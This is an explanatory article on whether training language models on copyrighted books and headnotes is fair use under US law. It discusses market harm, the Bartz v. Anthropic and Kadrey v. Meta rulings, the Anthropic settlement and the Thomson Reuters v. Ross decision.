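# Copyright infringement in language model training and the harm to markets for the source works

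## What is copied when a language model is trained, and what does fair use ask?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which small piece of text is likely to come next. To train it, a developer runs an enormous quantity of existing writing through the program and adjusts the program until its predictions improve. Much of that writing is under copyright. Developers have used books, newspaper articles, song lyrics and reference works without the owners' permission, and authors, publishers and news companies have responded with dozens of lawsuits in the United States. The main defense is fair use, a US doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. Courts ruling on fair use must consider, among other factors, how the copying affects the market for the copied work, and much of the litigation now concerns that effect.

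### One novel, many copies

Andrea Bartz, who wrote the thriller *The Lost Night*, and two other authors sued Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. The *Order on Fair Use* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California traces what Anthropic did with their books, so how the novel got into the company's files is unusually well documented.

The copying began in early 2021, when an Anthropic cofounder downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. That June he downloaded at least five million more from Library Genesis, a shadow library (an online collection of pirated books and papers), and in 2022 the company added at least two million from another, the Pirate Library Mirror. *The Lost Night* was in all three, so Anthropic had three copies of it and had paid for none. In 2024 the company switched to buying print books in bulk, many of them second-hand.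 Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. *The Lost Night* was among these books too, so Anthropic had at least four copies of it in a central library that it planned to keep forever.

Training required more copies of each book. When Anthropic's engineers picked a book for a training set, they first made a working copy from the library, then a cleaned copy without headers, footers and page numbers. The third copy was "tokenized", meaning that software cut the text into short strings of characters and replaced each string with a number from a fixed dictionary, because a model can only process numbers. Anthropic copied this version so many times during training that the company admitted even estimating the total would be impractical.

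The U.S. Copyright Office, in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), explains training with a line from Jane Austen that begins "There are few people in England". Given "There are few", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training software compares these probabilities with the word Austen wrote, "people", and slightly changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that "people" becomes a little more likely in that position. It repeats this for every token in the training set. The Office, which advises Congress on copyright, issued its analysis as a pre-publication version, and courts are free to disagree with it.

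During this process the computers briefly hold portions of the novel in memory. Whether those portions count as copies is uncertain, because US law recognizes a copy only if it lasts for "more than transitory duration". One appeals court held that 1.2 seconds in a buffer was too short, but another had earlier counted software held in memory long enough for a technician to read it. The answer matters little here because so many durable copies already exist.

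Whether the finished weights contain a copy is more contentious. The Office reasons that if a model can output passages of *The Lost Night* that nobody typed into the prompt, the text must be in the weights in some form, much as a JPEG file contains a photograph but stores it as a list of coefficients. Engineers call this memorization, and how much of it occurs is an empirical question.

Finally, the chatbot that the public uses makes another copy if it shows a user a passage of the book. Bartz and her fellow plaintiffs did not allege that Claude had ever done so, and Anthropic had put filters between the model and its users. Many products also use retrieval, which means that they fetch documents when a user asks a question and draw on them for the answer. The developer may keep those documents in its own database or pull them from a search engine each time. Both methods make copies, even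 if the model never trained on the documents.

### Why the copies matter even if the output looks nothing like the book

Copyright protects an author's expression, meaning the particular words and their arrangement. It does not protect facts or ideas, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), and an author's style gets no separate protection. Any novelist may write a thriller about a woman who looks again at an old friend's death, and may pace it the way Bartz does in *The Lost Night*. A chatbot's thriller with the same premise and pacing does not infringe the copyright in Bartz's novel if it shares no protected expression with it.

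A developer that copies works to train a language model may infringe copyright even if nobody ever reads the copies. The Copyright Act gives the owner several separate rights, the first of which is the right to reproduce the work in copies. Making an unauthorized copy infringes that right at the moment of copying, unless a defense applies, and deleting the copy afterwards does not undo the infringement. Most commenters to the U.S. Copyright Office accepted, or at least did not dispute, that gathering and preparing training data involves reproduction in this sense.

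Meta argued to the Copyright Office that training serves "to identify language patterns across a broad body of content" and not to extract anybody's protected expression. That argument offers a reason to excuse the copying, but it cannot show that no copying took place. It is also in tension with some of the evidence. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic came to value books like Bartz's for their creative expression, because customers wanted Claude to write compellingly and the easiest way to achieve that was to train it on books by people who already did.

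### The four factors

Judges invented fair use, and Congress wrote it into section 107 of the Copyright Act in 1976. The section contains four factors that a court must consider:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. how much of the work the user took, and how substantial that part was;
4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

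No single factor decides a case. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), the Supreme Court told judges to consider all four fair use factors and weigh the results together in light of the purposes of copyright.

The second factor favors Bartz because *The Lost Night* is a novel, and novels are creative works. The third at first appears to favor her too, because Anthropic copied the whole book. But the Copyright Office says that copying entire works may be reasonable where a developer has a transformative purpose, needs a large volume of text to achieve it, and lets little or none of that text reach the public. The outcome therefore depends mostly on the first and fourth factors.

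Fair use is an affirmative defense, so the developer bears the burden of proof. Anthropic asked for summary judgment, a ruling without trial that a court may give only when no material fact is genuinely in dispute, while resisting requests to disclose exactly which copies it had used for training. The court held the gaps in the record against the company. On market harm, copyright owners may have to identify the markets at issue, but according to the Copyright Office, which relied on a recent appeals ruling against the Internet Archive, they need not bring empirical data of their own. Owners who offer no evidence still take a large risk. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb recounts in *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026) that Meta won summary judgment in *Kadrey v. Meta* after the plaintiff authors offered no evidence for the theory of harm that the judge took most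 seriously.

Six older decisions supply most of the rules that lawyers now argue over.

*Harper & Row* concerned the memoirs of former President Gerald Ford. *Time* had agreed to pay $25,000 to print excerpts before publication, but *The Nation* obtained the manuscript first and ran a 2,250-word article containing at least 300 words of Ford's prose. *Time* then canceled and withheld the second half of the fee. The Supreme Court held that the article was not fair use. It called market effect "undoubtedly the single most important element of fair use" and said that a copyright owner can defeat the defense by showing that the use would harm the potential market for the work if it became widespread.

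*Campbell* concerned 2 Live Crew's rap parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman". The Court held that a commercial parody can be fair use. It also set the modern test for the first factor, which is whether the new work is transformative, meaning that it adds something new "with a further purpose or different character". The more transformative the use, the less the other factors count against it.

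In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, ruled against an oil company whose scientists photocopied journal articles for their files. The court counted the publishers' lost license fees as harm because a clearinghouse already sold permission to photocopy. It counted such losses only in markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed", since otherwise every unpaid fee would be a harm and the fourth factor would always favor the copyright owner.

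In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the same court ruled that Google made fair use of millions of library books when it scanned them to build a search engine that showed users short snippets. The court accepted the copying of whole books because the purpose was new and because readers could not piece together a usable substitute from scattered snippets.

In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court allowed Google's reuse of about 11,500 lines of Oracle's Java code in its Android phone software. Google had copied the code so that programmers could use skills they already had. Under the fourth factor, the Court considered the public benefits of the copying as well as the source and size of the financial loss.

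The Supreme Court decided *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* two years later. Warhol had made a screenprint of the musician Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and decades later his foundation licensed the print to a magazine. The Court considered only that licensing and found that it served substantially the same purpose as the photograph. It decided the first factor for Goldsmith because the print's new expression was not enough on its own to favor the foundation. Justice Gorsuch, concurring, thought that hanging the same picture in a nonprofit museum might well be fair use.

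Because *Warhol* ties the fair use analysis to a specific use, downloading *The Lost Night*, keeping it in a permanent library, training on it and retrieving it to answer a question could each get a different verdict. The Copyright Office thinks courts should consider them separately. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (a legal argument from somebody who is not a party to the case), prepared for the litigation against OpenAI, the law professor Matthew Sag (2026) disagrees in part. He argues that when a developer gets works from disreputable sources, that bears on the fourth factor and is not a separate use.

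The first and fourth factors are hard to separate because a use with a new purpose usually meets a different demand. A search index, for example, is not a substitute for a novel. Courts that find a use transformative therefore tend to find that it does little harm. *Campbell* strengthens this link by letting the weight of the fourth factor vary with the amount of harm and the strength of the showing on the other factors. Sag relies on this line of cases to argue that technical copying which never conveys the author's expression to a new audience is fair unless it causes significant market harm.

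Training a language model on a thriller turns the text into statistical weights, which is very different from entertaining a reader with it, and on that view the use is highly transformative. But the resulting model can write thrillers for the same readers. The purpose of the copying therefore favors fair use while the use of the product weighs against it, a conflict that did not arise with Google's book search.

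### Five ways to lose money

Bartz might suffer several kinds of market harm, and the law treats each differently, although commentators and courts speak of them as one.

*Direct substitution*, the classic injury, occurs when people take the protected text, or a close copy of it, from the AI product instead of from the owner. For example, a reader asks a chatbot for *The Lost Night* chapter by chapter, gets it, and does not buy the book. Cleary Gottlieb points to *Romanova v. Amilus* (2025), a Second Circuit opinion in which Judge Pierre Leval, whose writing shaped the modern doctrine, also emphasized uses that put the original's protected expression before the public. Retrieval can cause the same harm if the answer contains enough of the fetched document, or a close enough abridgment of it, that the user no longer needs the original.

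*Lost licensing revenue* is the fee that the developer would have paid for permission to train. It does not depend on the model's later output. In Bartz's case, the man Anthropic had hired to obtain books wrote to major publishers about licenses in spring 2024, then let the conversations lapse. The court thought he might have reached agreements had he kept going, as another technology company soon did with one major publisher. The judges in *Texaco* worried that counting lost fees as harm could be circular. A developer owes a fee only if the use is unfair, so a court that treats the missing fee as proof of unfairness has assumed its conclusion, unless it has an independent reason to recognize the market.

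*Market dilution* is the newest of these theories. Suppose people use the model to produce thousands of thrillers, none of which copies a sentence of Bartz's, and online shops fill up with them. Some readers buy those instead, and others never find *The Lost Night* among so many titles. The U.S. Copyright Office gives the same example with romance novels. It concedes that this is "uncharted territory" but would count the harm, because Congress referred to the "effect" of the use on the market without limiting the kind of effect. Meta told the Office that nobody has ever been penalized under the fourth factor merely for entering the market with works of the same type.

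Another harm is the *lost sale of the copy itself*. Anthropic downloaded *The Lost Night* three times when it could have bought it. For a single title the loss is the price of a book or two, which is trivial beside the other harms, but Anthropic took more than seven million copies this way. The Copyright Office regards using pirated collections to build a training library as a harm to the market for access to the works. A lawful purchase might still have earned Bartz nothing, because authors get no royalty on second-hand sales and Anthropic bought many of its print books used.

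*Lost visits to a website* hardly affect a novelist, but they affect a newspaper that reviews the novel. When people visit its site to read a review of *The Lost Night*, the newspaper earns money from advertisements and from the few who subscribe. If a search engine's AI answer tells them what the reviewer thought, they may not come. Publishers raised this with the Copyright Office, and *The New York Times* complained that AI products are designed to keep readers on the developers' own sites by giving them satisfying summaries. The loss is direct substitution if the answer reproduces the reviewer's sentences, but an answer that reports only that the reviewer found the ending weak may have taken nothing that copyright protects, even though the newspaper loses the same visit.

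### A loss and a harm that counts

Whether an owner has lost money is a question of fact that economists can investigate with sales figures, but how the loss affects a fair use defense is a question of law. A court may decide that a real loss doesn't weigh against the developer, or it may weigh likely harm to the market against the developer even if the owner hasn't yet lost money.

Courts deciding fair use sometimes disregard real losses. The court in *Authors Guild v. Google* accepted that snippets would cause some lost sales, for instance when a reader needs only a single fact and a snippet displays it. It disregarded those sales because the author does not own the fact. Similarly, the Supreme Court said in *Campbell* that copyright gives no remedy when a parody destroys demand for a song by making it look foolish. A court may also find harm where no money has changed hands or ever would.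 The Copyright Office cites a decision about a religious text that perhaps had no market value in the ordinary sense. The appeals court held that unauthorized copying could still reduce the text's value for winning converts.

In *Harper & Row*, *Time* had unquestionably refused to pay $12,500, but the appeals court found the harm minimal because it saw no proof that Ford's sentences, as opposed to the news in them, had led *Time* to cancel. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. It held that once the owner has shown a causal connection between the infringement and the lost revenue, the infringer must show that the loss would have happened without any taking of protected expression.

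Showing market harm from a language model requires a counterfactual, a situation to compare with the actual market, and there is more than one to choose from. Suppose, using invented figures, that Bartz's *The Lost Night* sells 10,000 copies in a year and would have sold 12,000 if nobody had ever built a model that writes thrillers. By that comparison, she has lost 2,000 sales. If the developer had instead trained on everything except her novel, the model would write thrillers about as well as it does now, and she might have sold 10,010 copies, which makes her loss ten. Both figures can be correct, and a judge could not use better sales data to decide which of them is "the effect of the use".

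## How did the first courts rule on training with books?

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco, ruling two days apart, became the first to decide whether fair use covers training a general-purpose language model on books. Both ruled for the developer on the training itself, but they disagreed about pirated copies and about which market harms count. Despite its win on training, one developer later agreed to pay $1.5 billion.

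### Bartz v. Anthropic

Andrea Bartz and two nonfiction writers, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic over nine of their books, including Graeber's *The Good Nurse* and Johnson's *The Feather Thief*. Anthropic had downloaded pirated copies of six of the books and later bought and scanned all nine. The company could have bought books from the start, but the court found that it preferred pirate sites because it wanted to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a "legal/practice/business slog".

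The authors filed the suit in August 2024 as a proposed class action, seeking to sue on behalf of every copyright owner in the same position. Anthropic asked for summary judgment on fair use before the court had decided whether to allow a class action. It said it had copied the books for a single use, training. The authors replied that building a permanent library was a separate use, and they also objected to the scanning of the purchased books.

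On June 23, 2025, Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled separately on each use Anthropic had made of the copies. He held that the training copies were fair use. The scans of purchased books were also fair use, because Anthropic destroyed each paper book as it made the digital one and so had no more copies than it had paid for. Stocking the library with pirated books was not fair use, and Alsup said he would hold a trial on those copies and on damages. He made no final ruling on copies that engineers had taken from the library for purposes other than training, because Anthropic had disclosed too little about them.

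### Kadrey v. Meta

In the other case, thirteen authors, most of them novelists, sued Meta, which owns Facebook and develops the Llama models. They included the comedian Sarah Silverman and the Pulitzer Prize winners Junot Díaz and Andrew Sean Greer.

Meta first tried to pay for books. Its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licenses, but the right to license books for AI training generally belonged to individual authors rather than publishers. Some publishers never replied, and only one proposed a price. In October 2022 Meta downloaded Library Genesis to test whether its books were useful for training, and planned to license them if they were. In the spring of 2023, after the question was escalated to chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, the company decided to train on the pirated copies. It dropped the license talks after confirming that Library Genesis already held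 most of what certain publishers had to offer. Early in 2024 it also downloaded Anna's Archive, a compilation of several shadow libraries. In all, Meta downloaded at least 666 copies of the thirteen authors' books.

Both the authors and Meta asked for summary judgment on whether Meta's copying was fair use. Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California sided with Meta on June 25, in *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025). The authors had argued that they were harmed by short regurgitated snippets and unpaid license fees, and he called both arguments "clear losers". (Alsup had also refused to count the fees.) Chhabria openly disagreed with Alsup about harm from a flood of competing AI-written books, which he thought could be a winning argument, but the authors had hardly mentioned it and had no evidence for it.

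He wrote that Meta's win did not make training on copyrighted books lawful in general, because these plaintiffs had "made the wrong arguments". The court had not yet certified a class, so the ruling affected only the thirteen plaintiffs, not the many other authors whose books Meta had used.

### Why both judges found training transformative

Alsup compared the model to a person learning to write. People may have to pay to get a book, but they don't pay again each time they remember it or draw on it. The authors objected that Anthropic's models had memorized the creative parts of their books. Alsup assumed for the ruling that the models could recite those books almost word for word, but this didn't change his decision because Anthropic's filters kept the text from reaching the public, much as Google had limited the snippets in its book search. He wrote that Anthropic had trained its models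 on the books to "turn a hard corner and create something different".

In *Kadrey*, Chhabria reached the same result without comparing training to human learning, which he thought was a poor analogy. A group of law professors had used the analogy against Meta, arguing that if a model reads a book as a person does, Meta's copy had the same purpose as any reader's copy. Chhabria replied that nobody reads a book the way a model trains on one, and that teaching one student doesn't give millions of people a writing tool. Since the analogy serves either side equally well, it probably shouldn't decide a case.

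Chhabria compared the purposes of the books and the model. People read novels and memoirs for entertainment or education, while they ask Llama to edit an email, translate a passage or write some code. Several of the plaintiffs testified that they used language models themselves for recipes, tax advice and research. Chhabria concluded that copying books to build such a tool had a different purpose from the books. He added in a footnote that training a model designed to write competing books could be less transformative than training a general-purpose one, because transformativeness "isn't an on-off switch".

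Meta also argued that it had used the books only for their functional elements, since a model learns statistics about word order, word choice and grammar. Chhabria rejected this argument because writers express themselves by choosing and ordering words, so those statistics are a product of the authors' expression. Google's book search would have worked just as well on books full of gibberish, whereas a language model needs good prose. He made this point under the second factor, the nature of the work, and gave it little weight in the outcome.

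Because he had found training highly transformative under the first factor, Chhabria wrote, the authors could defeat Meta's fair use defense only by winning decisively on market harm. Moderate harm, which might have been enough against an ordinary copier, would not have been enough.

### The case against calling it transformative

The best argument against fair use starts from *Warhol*. Under that decision, a commercial copier whose use shares the purpose of the original needs a good reason for borrowing from that particular work. A parodist has such a reason because a parody must evoke its target. Anthropic valued *The Lost Night* as an example of good writing and was not commenting on it.

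Alsup's own findings support this argument. He accepted that Anthropic could have trained its models without these books or any others, for instance by paying staff writers to produce good prose, though this would have cost more. On this view, the copying saved Anthropic the expense of commissioning the same kind of expression, and such savings are hard to describe as a new purpose. Alsup conceded that the authors had "a stronger point" here than elsewhere, but he answered that fair use requires only that the copying be reasonably necessary, and that a developer needing billions of words could reasonably use any given book.

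The Copyright Alliance, which represents creators, develops the argument from *Warhol* in a 2026 brief for the litigation against OpenAI. It contends that AI training has no transformative purpose, that *Warhol* significantly undermines the earlier technology decisions, and that developers are wrong to rely on *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. In another case, the AI Coalition for Data Integrity told an appeals court that the judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* had both misapplied *Warhol*. The Copyright Alliance had also filed an earlier brief in *Kadrey*. According to Law360's *Backers Of Meta, Authors Clash Over Fair Use In AI Training*, that brief argued that a transformative purpose should not be decisive when Llama was "clearly part of a commercial venture". Chhabria wrote that a court should not disregard the $460 billion to $1.4 trillion in revenue that Meta expected from generative AI over ten years,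 but he did not think it was enough to make the first factor weigh against Meta.

A month before the rulings, the U.S. Copyright Office had taken a position in between. It wrote that training a general model on a large and varied collection will often be transformative, but that the degree depends on what the developer then does with the model. Training is most transformative when the model is for research. If a developer trains on one type of work to make content for the same audience, the use is "at best, modestly transformative". The Office also rejected the comparison with human learning, reasoning that a student who copied every book in a library for her own education could not claim fair use and would have to buy or borrow the books instead.

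*US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*, by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, contrasts this sliding scale with the Trump administration's 2026 brief. The administration wants the court to treat training as an internal, transformative use and to consider acquisition, licensing and outputs separately.

*Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, an article in the *Houston Law Review*, defends that separation. It argues that releasing a model to the public makes the training more transformative, because people then use the model to create new, non-infringing works. If the model does produce an infringing passage, a court should judge that output as a separate use under *Warhol*, and the copyright owner can sue over it.

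Much depends on where "the use" ends. Nobody reads the training copies, so if the use ends with the finished weights, its purpose has little in common with that of a novel. If it extends to the product, some of the purposes overlap, since a person who asks a chatbot for a thriller wants roughly what Bartz sells. But a court has no way to separate those purposes from the rest. In *Warhol* the justices could rule on a magazine license without ruling on museum display, whereas a single training run uses the same copies to teach a model both to write thrillers and to explain tax forms. For general-purpose models such as Claude and Llama, the two judges' view is therefore easier to defend than the opposite view, provided that courts do not treat a finding that the use is "transformative" as also settling whether the product harms the market. The Copyright Office's doubts have more force against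 a model built only to write romance novels.

### Where the pirated copies fit

Alsup gave more weight to what Anthropic did with its pirated books than to its stated plans for them. The company had trained on some and kept the rest even after deciding never to train on them. Hundreds of engineers had access. He concluded that Anthropic was keeping a library, and that a library of stolen books has the same purpose as a library of purchased ones. At the hearing, Anthropic's own lawyer had said, "You can't just bless yourself by saying I have a research purpose", and had warned that taking textbooks on that excuse would destroy academic publishing. Alsup quoted the remark against the company. He found that all four fair use factors weighed against the pirated library.

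He also doubted that anyone could justify downloading a book from a pirate site when a bookshop sold it. He called such piracy "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the downloader trained on the book immediately and then deleted it, but he said he was not deciding the case on that rule.

Chhabria agreed that downloading a book is a different use from training on it, but he judged the download by its purpose. Because Meta downloaded the books to train Llama, which he found transformative, he found the downloading transformative too. He relied on the Google Books decision, in which the appeals court had considered Google's scanning in light of the search engine it was building. The authors argued that the downloads were piracy and therefore could not be fair use. He thought this assumed what they had to prove, because the fair use analysis determines whether the copying was unlawful.

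Chhabria said that Meta's use of shadow libraries could still have counted against it under the first and fourth factors if its downloads had earned those sites advertising revenue or helped other people to pirate books. The plaintiffs had no evidence of either. The law is unsettled on whether bad faith matters to fair use. Chhabria doubted that it should matter much, because a copier's motives do not affect whether readers will accept the result as a replacement for the book. Alsup likewise said that his ruling did not rest on bad faith.

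The judges ruled differently partly because their cases had different facts. Anthropic kept its books for any future use, while the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* could not show that Meta had downloaded books for anything other than training and the experiments leading up to it. A third company might download pirated novels, train on all of them within a week and delete the files. Under Chhabria's reasoning, the downloads would be lawful if the training was fair use. Alsup's remark about irredeemable infringement implies that they would be unlawful, but his actual ruling concerned a permanent library and leaves the question open.

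### The copy that nobody bought

The judges also disagreed about the sale lost when a company pirates a book instead of buying it. Alsup held that Anthropic's pirated copies displaced demand for the authors' books "copy for copy". Anthropic objected that one lost sale was too small to consider. He replied that the fourth factor requires a court to consider what would happen if the conduct became widespread, and that the publishing market would not survive if anybody with a loosely formed plan for a fair use could take books for free.

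In *Kadrey*, Chhabria addressed the same loss in a footnote, writing that training was so transformative that the loss of "isolated sales to AI developers" could not tip the balance against fair use. He gave the example of a researcher who downloads books from a shadow library to write an article about shadow libraries. That download would almost certainly be fair use, he wrote, though he conceded that Meta was better able than such a researcher to get the books elsewhere.

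The two judges considered different groups of people. Few companies train large language models, and if twenty of them each bought a copy of *The Lost Night*, Bartz would sell twenty more books. Alsup, however, considered everyone who might claim a fair purpose, including a reviewer who wants to quote a few lines. If everyone in that larger group took a copy without paying, the lost sales could be ruinous. Neither judge was wrong about the arithmetic, and the statute does not specify how broadly to define the conduct.

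Alsup's treatment of the scanned books shows that the size of a loss may matter little. He assumed that Anthropic would have bought new digital copies from the authors if the law had barred it from scanning second-hand paper books. He still called the fourth factor neutral for the scanned copies, because copyright does not entitle an author to charge again for a change of format. An author may therefore lose the same ebook sale whether Anthropic scanned a used book or took a pirated file, but the loss weighs against the company only in the second case.

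Matthew Sag would weigh this harm under the fourth factor, at least when the downloading is part of an integrated training process. In *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation*, Sag (2026) says the court should ask whether the developer bypassed an existing and economically meaningful market for lawful access. He does not think the answer is obvious, because fair use does not always require lawful acquisition and publishers at the time generally did not offer digital book collections for computational training. Whether buying and scanning millions of paper books was a reasonable alternative is, in his view, a question of fact.

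Anthropic spent many millions of dollars buying books in bulk, which is evidence that a well-funded company could buy books instead of pirating them. This might not have been workable in early 2021, when Anthropic was only weeks old and downloaded its first pirated collection.

Sag's approach could change the outcome of cases. Alsup analyzed the pirated library separately, so the value of the training could not help Anthropic. A court that follows Sag would weigh the lost sales against a highly transformative use, and the developer may win despite those losses. The Copyright Alliance takes a stricter position than Sag, arguing that knowingly taking works from pirate sources should weigh heavily against fair use.

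### What the settlement paid for

Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a jury trial over the pirated books, and he later certified a class of the books' copyright owners. US law lets copyright owners who registered their works in time claim statutory damages instead of proving a loss. These damages run from $750 to $30,000 per work in most cases and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. For the 482,460 works that the parties eventually listed, the total would be between about $362 million and $72 billion. Anthropic agreed in August 2025 to pay $1.5 billion.

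Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case from Alsup, gave the settlement final approval on July 20, 2026, and entered final judgment, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). Pawlak's *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court* (2026) reports that she overruled all 53 objections. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) notes that several appeals against the approval followed.

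The payment is about $3,000 per work before costs. Authors and publishers had claimed 440,490 of the listed works, or 91.3%, by April 2026, according to Silicon Canals. Anthropic is paying in four installments, the last due in September 2027. The list is much shorter than the seven million files that Anthropic downloaded, partly because the same title could appear many times, as with *The Good Nurse*, of which the company had five pirated copies.

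In return, the class gave up its claims over Anthropic's past conduct. *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes the settlement as resolving Anthropic's past liability for pirated works only. The settlement did not give Anthropic a license for future training.

Anthropic paid $1.5 billion because of what a jury might have awarded in statutory damages, which do not depend on lost sales. At an assumed $15 a copy, it could have bought every book on the list once for a little over $7 million, roughly one two-hundredth of that sum. The payment therefore does not measure what the authors lost or show that AI has damaged the book market.

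The settlement also sets no precedent for other developers, as The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* notes. The parties ended their dispute by contract, and Martínez-Olguín had to consider whether the terms were fair to the class members, not whether Anthropic had broken the law. Lawyers can still cite Alsup's June 2025 opinion for its reasoning, but it binds no other judge, because only a higher court can do that in the federal system. Chhabria disagreed with parts of it two days later. By settling, the parties also gave up the chance to have the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California, review Alsup's rulings on training and piracy, and appeals over a class settlement ordinarily concern the settlement's terms.

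### What is left of Kadrey

*Kadrey* has not settled. Soon after the main ruling, Chhabria also rejected the authors' claim that Meta had violated the Digital Millennium Copyright Act by removing copyright information from their books. He ruled in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Meta's Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* that the claim failed because he had already found the copying to be fair use.

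His rulings left open whether Meta had also distributed the books. Meta got its pirated collections through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which each user downloads small pieces of a file from many others and, by default, passes pieces on. A Meta engineer wrote a script to stop the company's machines from uploading files they had finished downloading, but apparently nothing stopped them from uploading during downloads. The authors say Meta must have uploaded at least some of what it took. Meta replies that this doesn't show it uploaded any of their books.

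Distribution is a separate right under the Copyright Act, so Meta cannot rely on the ruling about its own copies. The possible harm also differs, because Meta used its copy of a novel to train a model, while a stranger who received pieces of the same file from Meta probably wanted to read the book and might otherwise have bought it.

In June 2026 the authors asked for permission to appeal the ruling on training. A losing party usually has to wait until the trial court has resolved every claim. If the appeal goes ahead, the Ninth Circuit will ordinarily use the record Chhabria had, and the authors will not be able to add the evidence about book sales that he found missing.

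## What happens when the AI product competes directly with its source?

Judge Chhabria found Meta's training transformative because Llama has many uses that a novel doesn't. Ross Intelligence, a legal research startup, built an AI product that only found case law for lawyers. It trained the product on text from Westlaw, which Thomson Reuters already sold for the same purpose. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, held that this was not fair use, even though Ross's customers never saw any text that Thomson Reuters had written. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*, this was the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

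### How a headnote became a training example

Nobody owns the text of US judicial opinions, so any company may copy and sell them. Thomson Reuters makes its version more useful by adding headnotes, each a short statement of one point of law, which its editors write and place above the opinion. In the appeals court's opinion for *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) describes the editors' instructions. Editors should keep a headnote to 800 characters where possible and generally follow the court's language, but the headnote must make sense to a reader who doesn't have the opinion. When a lawyer clicks on a headnote, Westlaw jumps to the passage that supports it.

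Three computer science students at the University of Toronto founded Ross after entering an IBM competition. They wanted lawyers to be able to ask a question in plain language instead of typing keywords. To train the program to find passages that answer a question, Ross needed examples. It hired LegalEase Solutions, which wrote about 25,000 memos with help from a subcontractor. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions. The drafters labeled each passage "great", "good", "topical" or "irrelevant" according to how well it answered the question.

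The drafters used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to write the questions, because headnotes gave them "an easy way" of framing one. An invented headnote might read "A landlord who accepts rent after learning of a breach waives the right to evict for that breach." A drafter could turn this into a question by putting "Does" in front and adjusting the grammar. The drafter also needed a great passage for each question, and most often chose the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Thomson Reuters's editors had thus supplied the wording of the question and found the answer, although the answer was public text.

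Ross converted the memos into a machine-readable format and trained its program to recognize what makes a passage responsive to a question. When a lawyer typed in a question, the program searched about ten million judicial opinions and returned the relevant passages. It was not generative AI, so it could not write its own sentences, and all its answers came from the opinions. Ross used the headnotes only to train the program.

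In its petition to the appeals court, ROSS Intelligence (2025) said it used .076% of the more than 28 million headnotes on Westlaw, or roughly 21,000. The infringement ruling covers far fewer. Ross's own expert identified 2,830 headnotes where the memo question closely resembled the headnote but differed significantly from the opinion. The trial judge compared the texts himself and concluded that no reasonable juror could deny the copying of 2,243 of them. He had to check the opinions too because a headnote that merely repeats a judge's sentence adds nothing that Thomson Reuters could own.

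### Judge Bibas changes his mind

Thomson Reuters sued Ross in Delaware in 2020, and Ross shut down early the next year. The case went to Stephanos Bibas, a Third Circuit judge sitting temporarily as a trial judge.

In 2023 Bibas declined to decide fair use and left it to a jury. Morrison Foerster's *Reuters v. ROSS* reports his view that Ross's use of the headnotes was transformative if its program had merely analyzed their wording so that it could answer questions with passages from opinions. The parties disputed whether Ross had done only that. His doubts about market harm followed from the same dispute. *AI training, copyright infringement and fair use* (Sookman, 2025) reproduces his later explanation that if Ross had created "a brand-new research platform that serves a different purpose than Westlaw", it would not have been a substitute. Bibas had also wondered whether Thomson Reuters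 would ever use its headnotes to train AI tools or sell them for that purpose.

Four days before the jury trial was due to start, Bibas postponed it and invited both sides to ask for summary judgment again, as Mondaq's *AI Training, Fair Use and the Burdens of Being First* recounts. In February 2025 he ruled for Thomson Reuters without a jury. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not* explains that he now thought the parties really disagreed about how the law applied to the facts, which a judge can decide, rather than about the facts themselves.

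The judge decided the first fair use factor for Thomson Reuters because Ross had used the headnotes commercially, to build a tool that did the same job as Westlaw. The second factor favored Ross because headnotes are original but not very creative. The third also favored Ross. According to Debevoise's *An Early Win for Copyright Owners in AI Cases* (2025), the judge reasoned that the amount copied matters less than the amount that reaches the public, and Ross's users could not see any headnotes.

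On the fourth factor, Bibas considered two markets "obvious", the existing one for legal research platforms, where Ross meant to compete, and a potential one for data to train legal AI. He was no longer troubled that Thomson Reuters might not be selling such data, because the statute also protects potential markets and Ross had the burden of showing that it would not harm them. He gave the fourth factor the most weight, and together with the first it outweighed the two factors that Ross had won.

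Matthew Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, found the reasoning on the first factor thin. Courts had repeatedly excused copies that nobody reads, including those made for a plagiarism detector that stored students' essays and for two projects that made library books searchable. Sag wrote that the closest Bibas came to distinguishing these cases was observing that Ross retrieves opinions in response to a query much as Westlaw does with its headnotes.

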